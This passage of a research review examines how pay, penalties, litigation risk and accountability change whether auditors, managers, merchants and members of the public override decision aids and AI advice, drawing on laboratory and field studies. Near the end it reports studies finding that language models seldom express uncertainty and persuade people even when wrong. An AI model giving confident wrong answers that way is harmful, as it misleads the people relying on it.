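*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* attributes the difference between its results and Ashton's to his tournament prize and to his aid, which was right only about half the time. Its participants each earned a fixed $50 for a charity and had an aid that was right 80% of the time. Both differences probably matter, but they can't fully explain the results, because the students in the 1986 experiment departed from a formula that was right 70% of the time when they earned a fixed amount for each right answer.

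A better explanation is that the pressures reward different things. Pay and prizes reward being right or beating rivals, which can tempt people to try to improve on the aid. The threat of a lawsuit also rewards being able to defend a decision, which an auditor can do by pointing to the aid even if the decision proves wrong. The auditors in Gomaa and colleagues' study fit this explanation, because they relied on the aid more as their confidence fell.

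This may also explain why litigation risk had the opposite effect from Ashton's justification requirement. His auditors may have wanted to show their own reasoning. But an auditor who is sued after overriding the aid has to explain to a jury, which already knows the audit failed, why the firm's own tool seemed wrong, so litigation risk gives auditors a strong reason to follow the aid.

Time pressure works differently, because it leaves auditors little time to form a theory about why the aid's prediction is wrong, which they need in order to depart from it. This supports the idea that some overrides come from misplaced effort. With generous time, a simple task and little risk of a lawsuit, auditors stayed close to their own analysis and moved only 8% of the way toward the aid's figure.

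The effect of a penalty on reliance depends on which error it punishes. A penalty only for missing fraud pushes auditors to do more work whatever the aid predicts, so they appear to follow the aid when it warns of fraud and override it when it doesn't. Researchers who count only overrides will therefore find that the same penalty increases reliance if many of their cases carry fraud warnings and reduces it if few do.

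Relying more on an aid also helps only when its advice is good. The auditors who faced both risks in Gomaa and colleagues' experiment followed a recommendation they should have questioned, so a threat strong enough to stop auditors from wrongly overriding an aid may also stop them from overriding it when they should. When the researchers asked about practice, the main reasons given for low reliance on aids were uncertainty about their accuracy and a lack of refresher training, neither of which a firm can fix by adding penalties or pressure.

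## Overrides recorded in organisations that use decision aids

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or two, with small sums at stake. Organisations that use decision aids record real decisions over months or years. These records can show how often paid staff override an aid and sometimes how much the overrides worsen results. The best records come from hiring and retail. The most relevant study of finance professionals was unusable.

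### Analysts and auditors

Hunton, Arnold and Reck (2010), in *Decision Aid Reliance*, reported following a group of buy-side analysts, who research investments for funds and other investors, as they used a decision aid over time. They claimed that analysts who relied on it heavily made accurate forecasts whether or not the aid was accurate. The journal has since retracted the paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 33rd retraction* (2016), Bentley University concluded that Hunton had committed research misconduct. The journal's editors then looked for evidence that the data were valid and found none they considered credible. They found no misconduct by his co-authors. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against its claim about analysts.

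The retraction also weakens a result from the previous section. According to the notice, Bentley's report called into question "all of Dr. Hunton's work involving data", and Hunton was a co-author of Gomaa's 2008 experiment on litigation risk. The larger experiment with 235 auditors also found that litigation risk increased reliance. But the evidence that auditors follow an aid they doubt because it will protect them in court comes mainly from the 2008 experiment and needs independent confirmation.

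*Appropriate Audit Support System Use* (Dowling, 2009) used data from 569 auditors to examine what leads them to use their firms' systems appropriately. Appropriate use depended directly on auditors' intention to use the system properly and on outside control. Their intention depended on their attitude to the system, their confidence in using it and what their team and firm agreed was the right way to use it. Outside control was stronger when the system left auditors less freedom and when the firm's review process worked well. Hayes, by contrast, found that a colleague's example made no difference to auditors' intentions, though a single colleague exerts less pressure than a whole team in agreement. Dowling measured appropriate use, so the study does not show how often auditors overrode a recommendation or whether their audits were better when they followed it.

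Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, used interviews and internal documents to study a system that one of the four largest firms introduced when regulation became stricter. The system guided teams to comply with the firm's methodology and with auditing standards. A firm with such a system might record very few overrides even if its auditors disagreed with the system. For example, the auditors Farewell studied changed their inputs to get the sample size they wanted, so they would appear compliant in a log of final answers.

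### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The most detailed record of overrides comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that hired people for the same routine service job. The researchers could not name the job but compared it to data entry or call-centre work. A testing company gave applicants an online questionnaire and rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to take the colour into account but let them choose whom to hire. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 403,000 applicants, 91,319 hires and 445 managers.

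The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each green applicant passed over for a yellow one, and for each green or yellow applicant passed over for a red one. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible in that group of applicants. Suppose a manager has 10 green and 10 yellow applicants for 5 jobs and hires 4 greens and 1 yellow. The manager chose the yellow applicant over 6 greens, which makes 6 exceptions. Hiring 5 yellows would have made 50, the maximum, so the rate is 12%, although one hire in five went against the test. The average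 rate of 22% is therefore not the share of hires that went against the test. Managers did take the colours into account, since 86% of workers came from groups in which the manager followed the test more closely than random hiring would have.

Among managers at the same location, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher went with tenure 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week for the median worker. This held after the researchers controlled for the number of applicants and the mix of colours each manager faced. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. Its benefit at an average location was 0.23 on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit was 0.14 smaller for each standard deviation of extra exceptions. If that relationship is linear, a location with an exception rate about 1.6 standard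 deviations above average gained nothing.

A manager could have good reasons to make many exceptions, for instance if the green applicants that month were unusually weak. The people hired as exceptions should then stay longer than the applicants they displaced. The researchers could check this only for passed-over applicants whom a firm hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over greens and yellows stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them, and both differences were statistically significant. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the managers because it excludes passed-over applicants who were never hired.

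Managers might also have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers, but exceptions had no clear relationship with output per hour in the six firms that recorded it. The estimate was slightly negative and precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain.

The data don't include each manager's pay, but someone at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters often had financial incentives to meet targets. Recruiters always had targets for filling vacancies, such as 20 new people by the first of March, and often had targets for how many hires stayed 90 days or how many interviews they conducted. A recruiter who is short of people in late February has a good reason to hire an applicant rated yellow who can start on Monday. Incentives would cause that override too, but the recruiter would be trying to fill a vacancy on time, whereas the laboratory participants were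 trying to outguess the aid. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could give managers more feedback on their hires or tie pay more closely to performance. The bond-rating and honours experiments give firms a reason to try these changes at a few locations first.

### Merchants who overruled stock and price recommendations

Retailers can test overrides more directly than the hiring data allow, by following the tool in some shops and the human in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha reported one such experiment at a car-parts retailer in 2020, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. For 4,397 products that a data-driven tool had flagged for removal from shops, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of shops and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered profits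 on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, and merchants may know which cars will soon need the part.

Five years later, the same two researchers and a third found the opposite average effect in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm, and their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. In the product groups for which Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele give figures, merchants changed between 72% and 82% of forecasts, by an average of 12% to 17%.

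Their web appendix gives a condition for when such changes help, a counterpart for numerical answers of the earlier arithmetic on overrides. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change. After the change, the variance of the error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Changes unrelated to the algorithm's errors have zero covariance with them, so they only add noise. Changes reduce the variance of the error only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), where ε is the algorithm's error and η is the change. In this experiment the variance of the changes was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181. It was −2,065, and the variance of the error fell by about 1,768. A merchant with real private knowledge can therefore still make the forecast worse, if that knowledge removes less error than the accompanying noise adds.

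Merchants' changes again helped most on growing products, where they cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35. They left the error almost unchanged on established products (2.26 and 2.25). Growing products were only 3% of the total. The top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for about 97% of the gain from merchants' changes. For products between the 10th and 40th percentiles, the algorithm alone earned more.

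The researchers treat a product's margin as a measure of merchants' motivation, which makes this the closest of these field studies to the laboratory question. The table compares high- and low-margin established products, so novelty cannot explain the difference.

| Established products | High margin | Low margin |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that merchants changed | 82% | 79% |
| Average size of the change | 17% | 13% |
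| Effect on squared forecast error | Fell by 0.55 | Rose by 0.53 |
| Effect on profit, in standard deviations | Rose by 0.12 | Fell by 0.01 |

Merchants overrode the algorithm slightly more for high-margin products, where more money was at stake, as laboratory findings suggest they would. But these overrides were better than those for low-margin products. The change in error for low-margin products was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was. High-margin products also sell in larger numbers, and merchants probably follow them more closely all year, so motivation may have improved overrides by building up knowledge rather than by raising effort on the day.

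In the first experiment the merchants replaced the tool's decision, while in the second they adjusted one input and the algorithm still worked out how much stock to hold. Letting merchants adjust only an input may limit the damage from a bad judgment, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements.

At the fashion chain Zara, managers set clearance prices with the help of an optimisation tool. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer* reports that, in a controlled test in all Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6% compared with the informal process it replaced. This figure does not measure the revenue lost when managers override the tool. After Zara adopted the tool worldwide, managers began to ignore it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance campaigns to find out why, and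 pointed to a lack of trust that made managers stick with their existing practices.

IESE Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports that showing Zara's managers their revenue in an easier-to-interpret form increased adherence among those who had ignored the tool most. The tool's optimisation did not change, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Managers for countries where Zara owned the stores had already been considering the new measure, and their adherence rose only slightly.

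Outside these experiments, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually helped. Unequal consequences for forecasting too high and too low could explain some of this. A planner whom colleagues blame for empty shelves, but not for a full warehouse, will raise forecasts in the same way that an auditor who fears missing a fraud extends the audit.

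### Courts, child protection and hospitals

Public bodies and hospitals also record many overrides. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk score 70% of the time, and that several studies from 2025 found frequent overrides. In one study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. The researchers trained a model on details that the judges could see, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. These details helped predict the decisions of the better judges but made predictions worse for the others. The better judges may therefore have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, but the sample is small, and predicting judges' decisions does not prove why some decided better.

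In child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial of an algorithmic tool with hundreds of professionals. It cites four earlier studies as evidence of a pattern of poor human overrides. Its findings suggest simplifying the tool, whereas other researchers have responded by building more elaborate algorithms that work around human bias. This agrees with Zara's experience, where the presentation rather than the calculation needed attention.

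Medicine has the highest override rates. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. The paper argues that researchers are wrong to treat these overrides as failures, because each one shows which of two treatments an expert prefers for a particular patient, and the outcome can be observed later. Developers could train better tools on these preferences.

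The argument is right that a high override rate does not imply a high error rate. If nine in ten alerts are false alarms, a clinician who overrides 90% of alerts may be making no mistakes. The argument is weaker as a proposal for training tools on overrides, since it assumes that the clinician weighed the alert. Many of Sieck and Arkes's participants contradicted the equation without looking at it, and a hurried doctor can dismiss an alert in the same way. Clinicians' preferences also reflect their incentives, so a tool trained on the overrides of people who fear lawsuits would learn to recommend defensive medicine.

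### What the records leave out

Organisations can seldom tell whether an override was a mistake, because they don't know what would have happened if the person had followed the aid. Suppose a bank's tool rejects applicants with more than a 5% chance of default because loans above that rate lose money. A loan officer approves 100 of the rejected applicants, and 10 of them default. The 100 loans lose money as a group, even though 90 are repaid. But if 30% of all the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the officer was far better than chance at choosing among them. If the officer instead turns down 100 people whom the tool would have approved, nobody learns how many would have repaid. Nor does anyone learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released or, in most cases, how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Records can therefore reveal mistaken approvals much more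 easily than mistaken rejections.

The retail experiments avoid this problem because the retailer tried both choices in comparable shops. An audit firm can't audit the same client twice, but it could apply both the aid's plan and the auditor's plan to past clients whose accounts later proved right or wrong.

Hiring records can also show exceptions even when a manager follows the test. Hoffman and colleagues did not see job offers, so they could not tell applicants who were rejected from those who declined. Suppose a manager with 5 green and 10 yellow applicants offers all 5 jobs to the greens, 2 decline, and 2 yellows take their places. The data would show 4 exceptions out of a possible 25, although the manager followed the test. The researchers repeated their analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which covered 84% of hires, and got the same result. The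 average group had about two and a half greens for every hire, so refusals are unlikely to explain most exceptions.

Researchers find it just as hard to establish what the person knew. An experimenter can control this. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who replaced some of the AI's answers knew that it was 85% accurate, and the researchers could estimate that the replacements were right only about a quarter of the time. A manager's notes rarely contain either figure, so researchers have to infer private knowledge from results, as in the hiring study, or look for extra facts that predict good decisions, as in the study of judges. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) tests whether college advisers use information that their algorithm does not have.

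The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of incentives. None of these field studies varied pay while keeping the tool the same, so they don't show whether performance pay made people override more. Managers with bonuses also hold different jobs and face different pressures from managers without them, so a simple comparison between the two groups would not isolate the effect of pay. A firm could measure that effect more cleanly by introducing a bonus for accuracy at some locations before others, as the 15 firms did with the hiring test.

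### Agreement with the laboratory

Field and laboratory studies both find that paid professionals often override useful aids, and that many of these overrides do harm. The hiring managers and car-parts merchants resemble Ashton's auditors in this respect. The professionals had months or years of practice, which evidently did not stop them from overriding the aids. But practice teaches little without feedback, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired.

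Where the laboratory and field results disagree, the most likely reason is that users differed in how much they knew beyond the tool. The 1986 students and Ashton's auditors had little or nothing to add to their formulas. A merchant with a new product has knowledge that the forecast lacks, and overrides on such products helped in both retail experiments. The laboratory result is therefore a better guide to jobs in which the person and the tool have the same information than to jobs in which the person knows more.

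Feedback also had a different effect at Zara, where managers followed the tool more when they could see their revenue clearly. The 1986 students followed their formula less when they learned whether each answer was right. The students saw each of the formula's errors separately, whereas revenue from a clearance campaign combines sales at many prices, so one bad recommendation is hard to notice and managers can judge the tool by the total.

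## Experiments on incentives and accountability with AI advice

The 1986 students and Ashton's auditors had a formula that produced only a prediction or score. People who use AI tools now usually get a finished answer, sometimes with reasons, and researchers have begun to vary pay and stakes in experiments with these tools. Few of these experiments can show whether motivated people still override accurate advice, because that requires a tool clearly better than its user, and several researchers deliberately chose cases the tool often got wrong. In the best test with an accurate tool, pay for accuracy moved people toward its advice.

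### Paying people who have an accurate algorithm

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (published in *Management Science* in January 2026), had 1,489 people estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third worked alone. The others made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's prediction and then gave a final estimate. The algorithm was a statistical model trained on about 12,000 listings. Half of the people who saw its predictions read that it also drew on five experts in the local property market. Within each group, some people earned a fixed sum, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

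The algorithm's estimates predicted the true price much better than the participants' own first estimates did. When the researchers predicted the true price from both, raising the algorithm's estimate by 1 raised the prediction by about 0.85 to 0.87, while raising the participant's by 1 added only 0.03 to 0.05. As in the 1986 honours task, the best strategy was to put nearly all the weight on the tool.

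Incentive pay led people closer to that strategy. People on performance pay moved about 10 percentage points further from their first estimate toward the algorithm's figure than people on fixed pay, and people in the tournament about 7 points further. With the plain algorithm, performance pay had its largest effect (14 points) on the first apartment, so people did not need experience with the algorithm to respond this way.

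The extra reliance is hard to reconcile with the idea that motivated people waste their effort second-guessing a tool. People with advice worked about 7 seconds longer per apartment under performance pay, and spent nearly all of that extra time on the first estimate, before they saw the algorithm's figure. Although they had worked harder on their own estimates, they gave them up more readily. With the plain algorithm, the extra time did not make first estimates more accurate.

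The experiment also gives little support to the idea that pay pushes overconfident people away from a tool. Performance pay raised the weight on advice by 8 points among the 641 overconfident participants and by 15 points among the other 348. People can overrate their own estimates and still think the algorithm's are better. The smaller increase among overconfident participants is in the direction the idea predicts, but the difference could be due to chance.

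An abstract of the study under an earlier title, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts these results with the 1986 and 1990 findings and reports that pay also improved performance. The later analysis only weakly supports the claim about pay. People who saw the algorithm's predictions made much smaller errors than people who worked alone, but pay did not significantly reduce their final error. In simulated final estimates that excluded random variation in how much weight people gave the advice, performance pay lowered the price error by about 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a reduction of more than 20 from having the advice. Tournament pay had no significant effect in the simulation.

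One result resembles Ashton's. From the second apartment to the fifth, competing in the tournament cut the error of people working alone by about 10 but did not help people who saw the plain algorithm's predictions. The resemblance is weak because this difference, though significant at the 5% level, did not appear clearly on the first apartment or the last five. Nothing in the data supports the stronger claim that pay makes people with a decision aid perform worse.

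The Dutch admissions experiment described earlier also found that people relied slightly more on the tool when they were paid. In both experiments, people saw the tool's figure for every case and could move part of the way toward it. The 1986 students had to answer yes or no, so they could only follow the formula or contradict it. That difference may explain some of the disagreement between the findings. It also means the newer result is a better guide to estimates, such as the size of a loan loss, than to yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a client is committing fraud.

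### Paying people to work alone

Incentives can also reward independence instead of accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model of a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> be the chances that the AI and the person are right, *γ* the reward for a right answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one and *λ* the cost of the effort of solving. The person does best to accept when

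*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

Suppose solving a problem takes effort worth 1 cent, a right answer earns 6 cents, and a wrong answer carries no penalty. Accepting the AI's answer is then worthwhile even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than the person. If a right answer earns 60 cents, that margin shrinks to less than 2 points. Higher stakes should therefore make people less willing to accept answers worse than their own, but they never justify overriding a more accurate AI, because the margin never falls below zero. In this model, people who override a more accurate AI must have misjudged its accuracy or their own.

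Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for solving problems alone. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, people saw the AI's answer and a rating of its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image alone on a screen that no longer showed it. Under standard pay, every right answer earned 6 pence. Under a flat bonus, a right answer earned 3 pence, or 6 if the person had solved the image alone. Under a targeted bonus, a right answer earned 3 pence, or 9 if the person had solved the image alone and the AI's confidence was low.

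| Type of image | Accepted the AI's answer: standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus | Correct: standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| People better than AI | 22% | 15% | 13% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| About equal | 49% | 18% | 32% | 61% | 60% | 60% |

The first row comes closest to the older question. Both bonuses made people accept a better AI's answer much less often, yet their accuracy rose. Many were still using the AI's answer. In the flat-bonus group, participants often chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer from memory, at a rate of 45% against 17% under standard pay. One participant wrote that they would solve the task to collect the bonus even when the AI was right. Counting clicks on "accept" would therefore suggest a collapse in reliance, even though the final answers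 show little harm.

Across all images, accuracy was 64.3% under standard pay, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both differences from standard pay, but each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small would ordinarily be far from significant, so the p-values probably depend on how the analysis weights the data. The large falls in acceptance are much more reliable findings than the small changes in accuracy. People on the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer images than the standard group (23.6 against 25.4).

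### Raising the stakes when the AI is often wrong

Other experiments raised the stakes for people using a tool that made many mistakes. They show how people handle bad advice under pressure, which also matters for accurate tools, because a tool that is 95% accurate is still wrong in one case in 20.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that people deferred more to wrong advice when more depended on the answer. He asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the possible bonus was £4.50. The raised-stakes group spent longer on each case when using the AI, but was no more accurate overall and gave more wrong answers on the cases the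 AI got wrong.

The bonus rules make this result more surprising. Participants in the raised-stakes group believed they would lose the whole bonus if their accuracy fell to 75%, so someone who copied an AI that was right 70% of the time would have expected no bonus. In the low-stakes group the cut-off was 60%, so copying would still have earned part of the bonus. Participants had some chance to notice the AI's accuracy, because they had practised with an AI that was right on 14 of 20 cases and had seen the correct answers. Pay alone therefore gave the raised-stakes group more reason to depart from the AI. Johnson suggests that people who could not check their own judgment may have deferred under pressure, perhaps to share responsibility for the outcome, much as auditors facing a lawsuit seem to do.

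He also links the errors to longer thought, but his estimates support a weaker conclusion. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time went with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it. In the raised-stakes group, the odds ratio works out at about 1, so extra time made no difference. Raising the stakes seems to have removed the benefit of thinking longer without making longer thought harmful. Even that is tentative, because the study had only 52 people and the test of whether they stood by right answers gave a p-value of 0.054.

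A second paper with nearly the same title, Haduong and Smith's *Raising the Stakes* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, 85 online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's prediction and answered again. Some expected fixed pay, while others expected to lose money for each mistake, either 80 cents from a $2 bonus or 10 cents from a $1 bonus. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, workers facing the 80-cent loss switched to the AI's answer more often than those on fixed pay (p = 0.008). Workers facing the 10-cent loss resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay (p = 0.013).

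Both effects were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means that the groups do not overlap at all. Accuracy was 48% or 49% whatever the pay, on a task where coin-flipping scores 50%. It had little room to rise, because the AI was right on only half of the reviews from which the researchers drew the task, although it was right on 86% of a larger test set. The experiment shows that pay can change how people use advice, but not whether it makes them better or worse at using a good tool.

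The best evidence that stakes reduce uncritical acceptance comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. The AI, a language model, got these questions wrong almost every time. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

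| Experiment and pay | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, stakes | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, stakes | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, stakes | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

With the AI available, stakes raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in every experiment. In Studies 2 and 3, people had to ask for the advice, and with stakes they asked less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically, and stakes still raised accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer, but they found no sign of that.

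Even with this improvement, people with the AI did far worse than those without it. In Study 2, participants with stakes and the AI answered 17% of questions correctly, declined to answer 2%, and got about 81% wrong. They would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for participants without the AI. Letting everyone decline to answer without penalty did not protect them, and neither did reminding them of the stakes before every question in Study 3.

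Pay thus moved people toward Greiner's accurate algorithm and away from Marcoccia's faulty one. The two experiments used different tasks, and each held the quality of the tool fixed, so they don't establish that pay makes people better judges of advice. People may instead have known that they could not price a Viennese apartment but might remember a film.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave participants an AI assistant for reasoning problems and covertly varied whether its answers were right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) counts more than 1,300 participants across three experiments. In the third, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. Shaw and Nave report that a correct assistant increased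 the gains from this treatment, while a faulty one still reduced accuracy. This is the opposite of the 1986 pattern, in which pay and feedback each went with lower accuracy when people had a good formula. Because the same people received the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### A fluent answer compared with a bare score

Sieck and Arkes's participants could click a button to see a reliable equation's prediction, but usually did not. Marcoccia's participants asked an AI that was nearly always wrong for advice on about nine questions in ten when nothing was at stake. The tasks explain part of the difference, since people have opinions about jurors but know they have forgotten the details of a film. Still, people consulted and trusted the chatbot too much, which is nearly the reverse of the older problem with formulas.

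A person who wonders whether a score is wrong can rely only on their own reasoning, and may still have to convert the score into an answer. A language model gives the answer in the form the task requires. Marcoccia and colleagues think a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. Participants' confidence fits this account. Without stakes, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it, although they were right about a third as often.

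The AI in those experiments had instructions to answer briefly, so a plausible answer had this effect even without an argument to support it. Giving reasons may strengthen the effect. In a second experiment with 76 workers, Haduong and Smith highlighted the words in each review that had most influenced the AI's prediction. With the highlighting, the gain they had previously found from high stakes was no longer significant, and workers facing the 10-cent loss resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay. The effects were again tiny, and highlighted words are a crude explanation. A few workers trusted the AI less when it highlighted words that made no sense, so reasons can also expose a mistake if the user can judge them.

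Chatbots also usually don't give an error rate. The students in the 1986 study knew their formula's error rate, but the answers about films came without one. Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as notoriously unlikely to express uncertainty. They also cite studies, the latest from 2026, that find these models unusually persuasive, and others that find them persuasive even when they spread misinformation.

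By the earlier arithmetic, a persuasive tool makes people override it less often but does not necessarily help them choose which cases to override. That raises accuracy if the tool is nearly always right and lowers it if the tool is often wrong. The film experiments therefore exaggerate the danger for most uses of a current model. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reported in July 2026 that all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. With such an AI, answering more often would mostly be sensible.

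### Having to answer for the decision

Researchers have studied how accountability affects people's use of AI advice much less than they have studied the effect of pay. The most cited study, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), predates today's tools. It found that people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to rely uncritically on an automated aid and made fewer errors from following it against other evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues see their own result with stakes as a parallel. Both results concern acceptance of bad advice, so neither shows whether accountability also leads people to reject good advice, as Ashton's justification requirement seems to have done.

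Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which responsibility for a decision overrode managers' logical reasoning and made their reliance on AI less appropriate. The researchers asked the managers what they would do and did not observe them at work, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on pay.

A justification requirement could also have a different effect when the tool gives reasons. Ashton's auditors could cite only a score, while an auditor using a language model can copy its explanation into the audit file. If people override an aid partly because they cannot defend its advice, reasons should make them override it less often, including when the aid is wrong. This is an inference from the older accounting work, and a test would need to vary both whether auditors must justify their judgments and whether the tool gives reasons.

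### Auditors and evidence from AI systems

The main result for auditors is still distrust of AI advice. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studied complex estimates, figures that managers have to judge because no market price or invoice determines them. Auditors in the experiment received evidence that contradicted management's estimate. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist, especially if management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a person.

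The result resembles an override that leaves the accounts closer to what the client wanted. If managers tend to choose favourable figures, any error would leave investors with overstated accounts. But the experiment compared two sources of the same evidence, so it shows that auditors treat the sources differently, not that the system was right. Auditors may have been wrong to trust the human specialist, and discounting both sources may have been wise.

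Later studies have mostly examined when this distrust appears. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence. If so, pressure to be accurate should reduce the discounting, because motivated auditors would examine the evidence and rely less on its source. Ashton's results suggest the opposite. Both may be right, since auditors could override an aid either because they use a shortcut or because they trust an elaborate theory of their own, but testing this would require an experiment that varies both the source and the pressure.

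Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, write that professionals' reluctance to rely on algorithms depends heavily on context. They separate decisions about running a business from decisions about what to report to outsiders, such as investors and regulators. Reporting decisions carry more accountability.

In a study of algorithmic estimates reported by Gies College of Business (2025), Ulla and Commerford found that a firm's description of how its AI adapts also influences how far people trust and rely on it. Similarly, Greiner's participants who read that the algorithm also used the advice of five experts gave it about 4 percentage points more weight.

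These audit studies vary the source of the advice, the kind of decision or the description of the system, but not what the auditor stands to gain or lose. The evidence on pay and AI advice comes from members of the public who priced apartments and answered quizzes for small sums. Applying it to auditors means assuming that professional pride, reviewers and clients would not change the result. The older research gives little support for that assumption, since litigation risk, penalties and prizes each affected auditors differently.

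### People with AI compared with the better of the two alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled earlier experiments to see whether people working with AI beat the better of the two working alone. On average they did worse. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person. This matches the older finding that people with an accurate aid do better than they would unaided but do not beat the aid. Johnson's paper, presented in 2026, still describes the promised benefits of working with AI as not fully realised.

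The newer experiments suggest that pay can reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Pay led Greiner's participants to give the algorithm more weight, but they would have done better giving it even more. Holstein's targeted bonus raised accuracy most on images that people classified better than the AI, where the pooled results also found room for gains. But the bonus depends on knowing in advance which cases those are. Holstein and colleagues used the AI's confidence to identify them, which works only if the AI is less confident in those cases.

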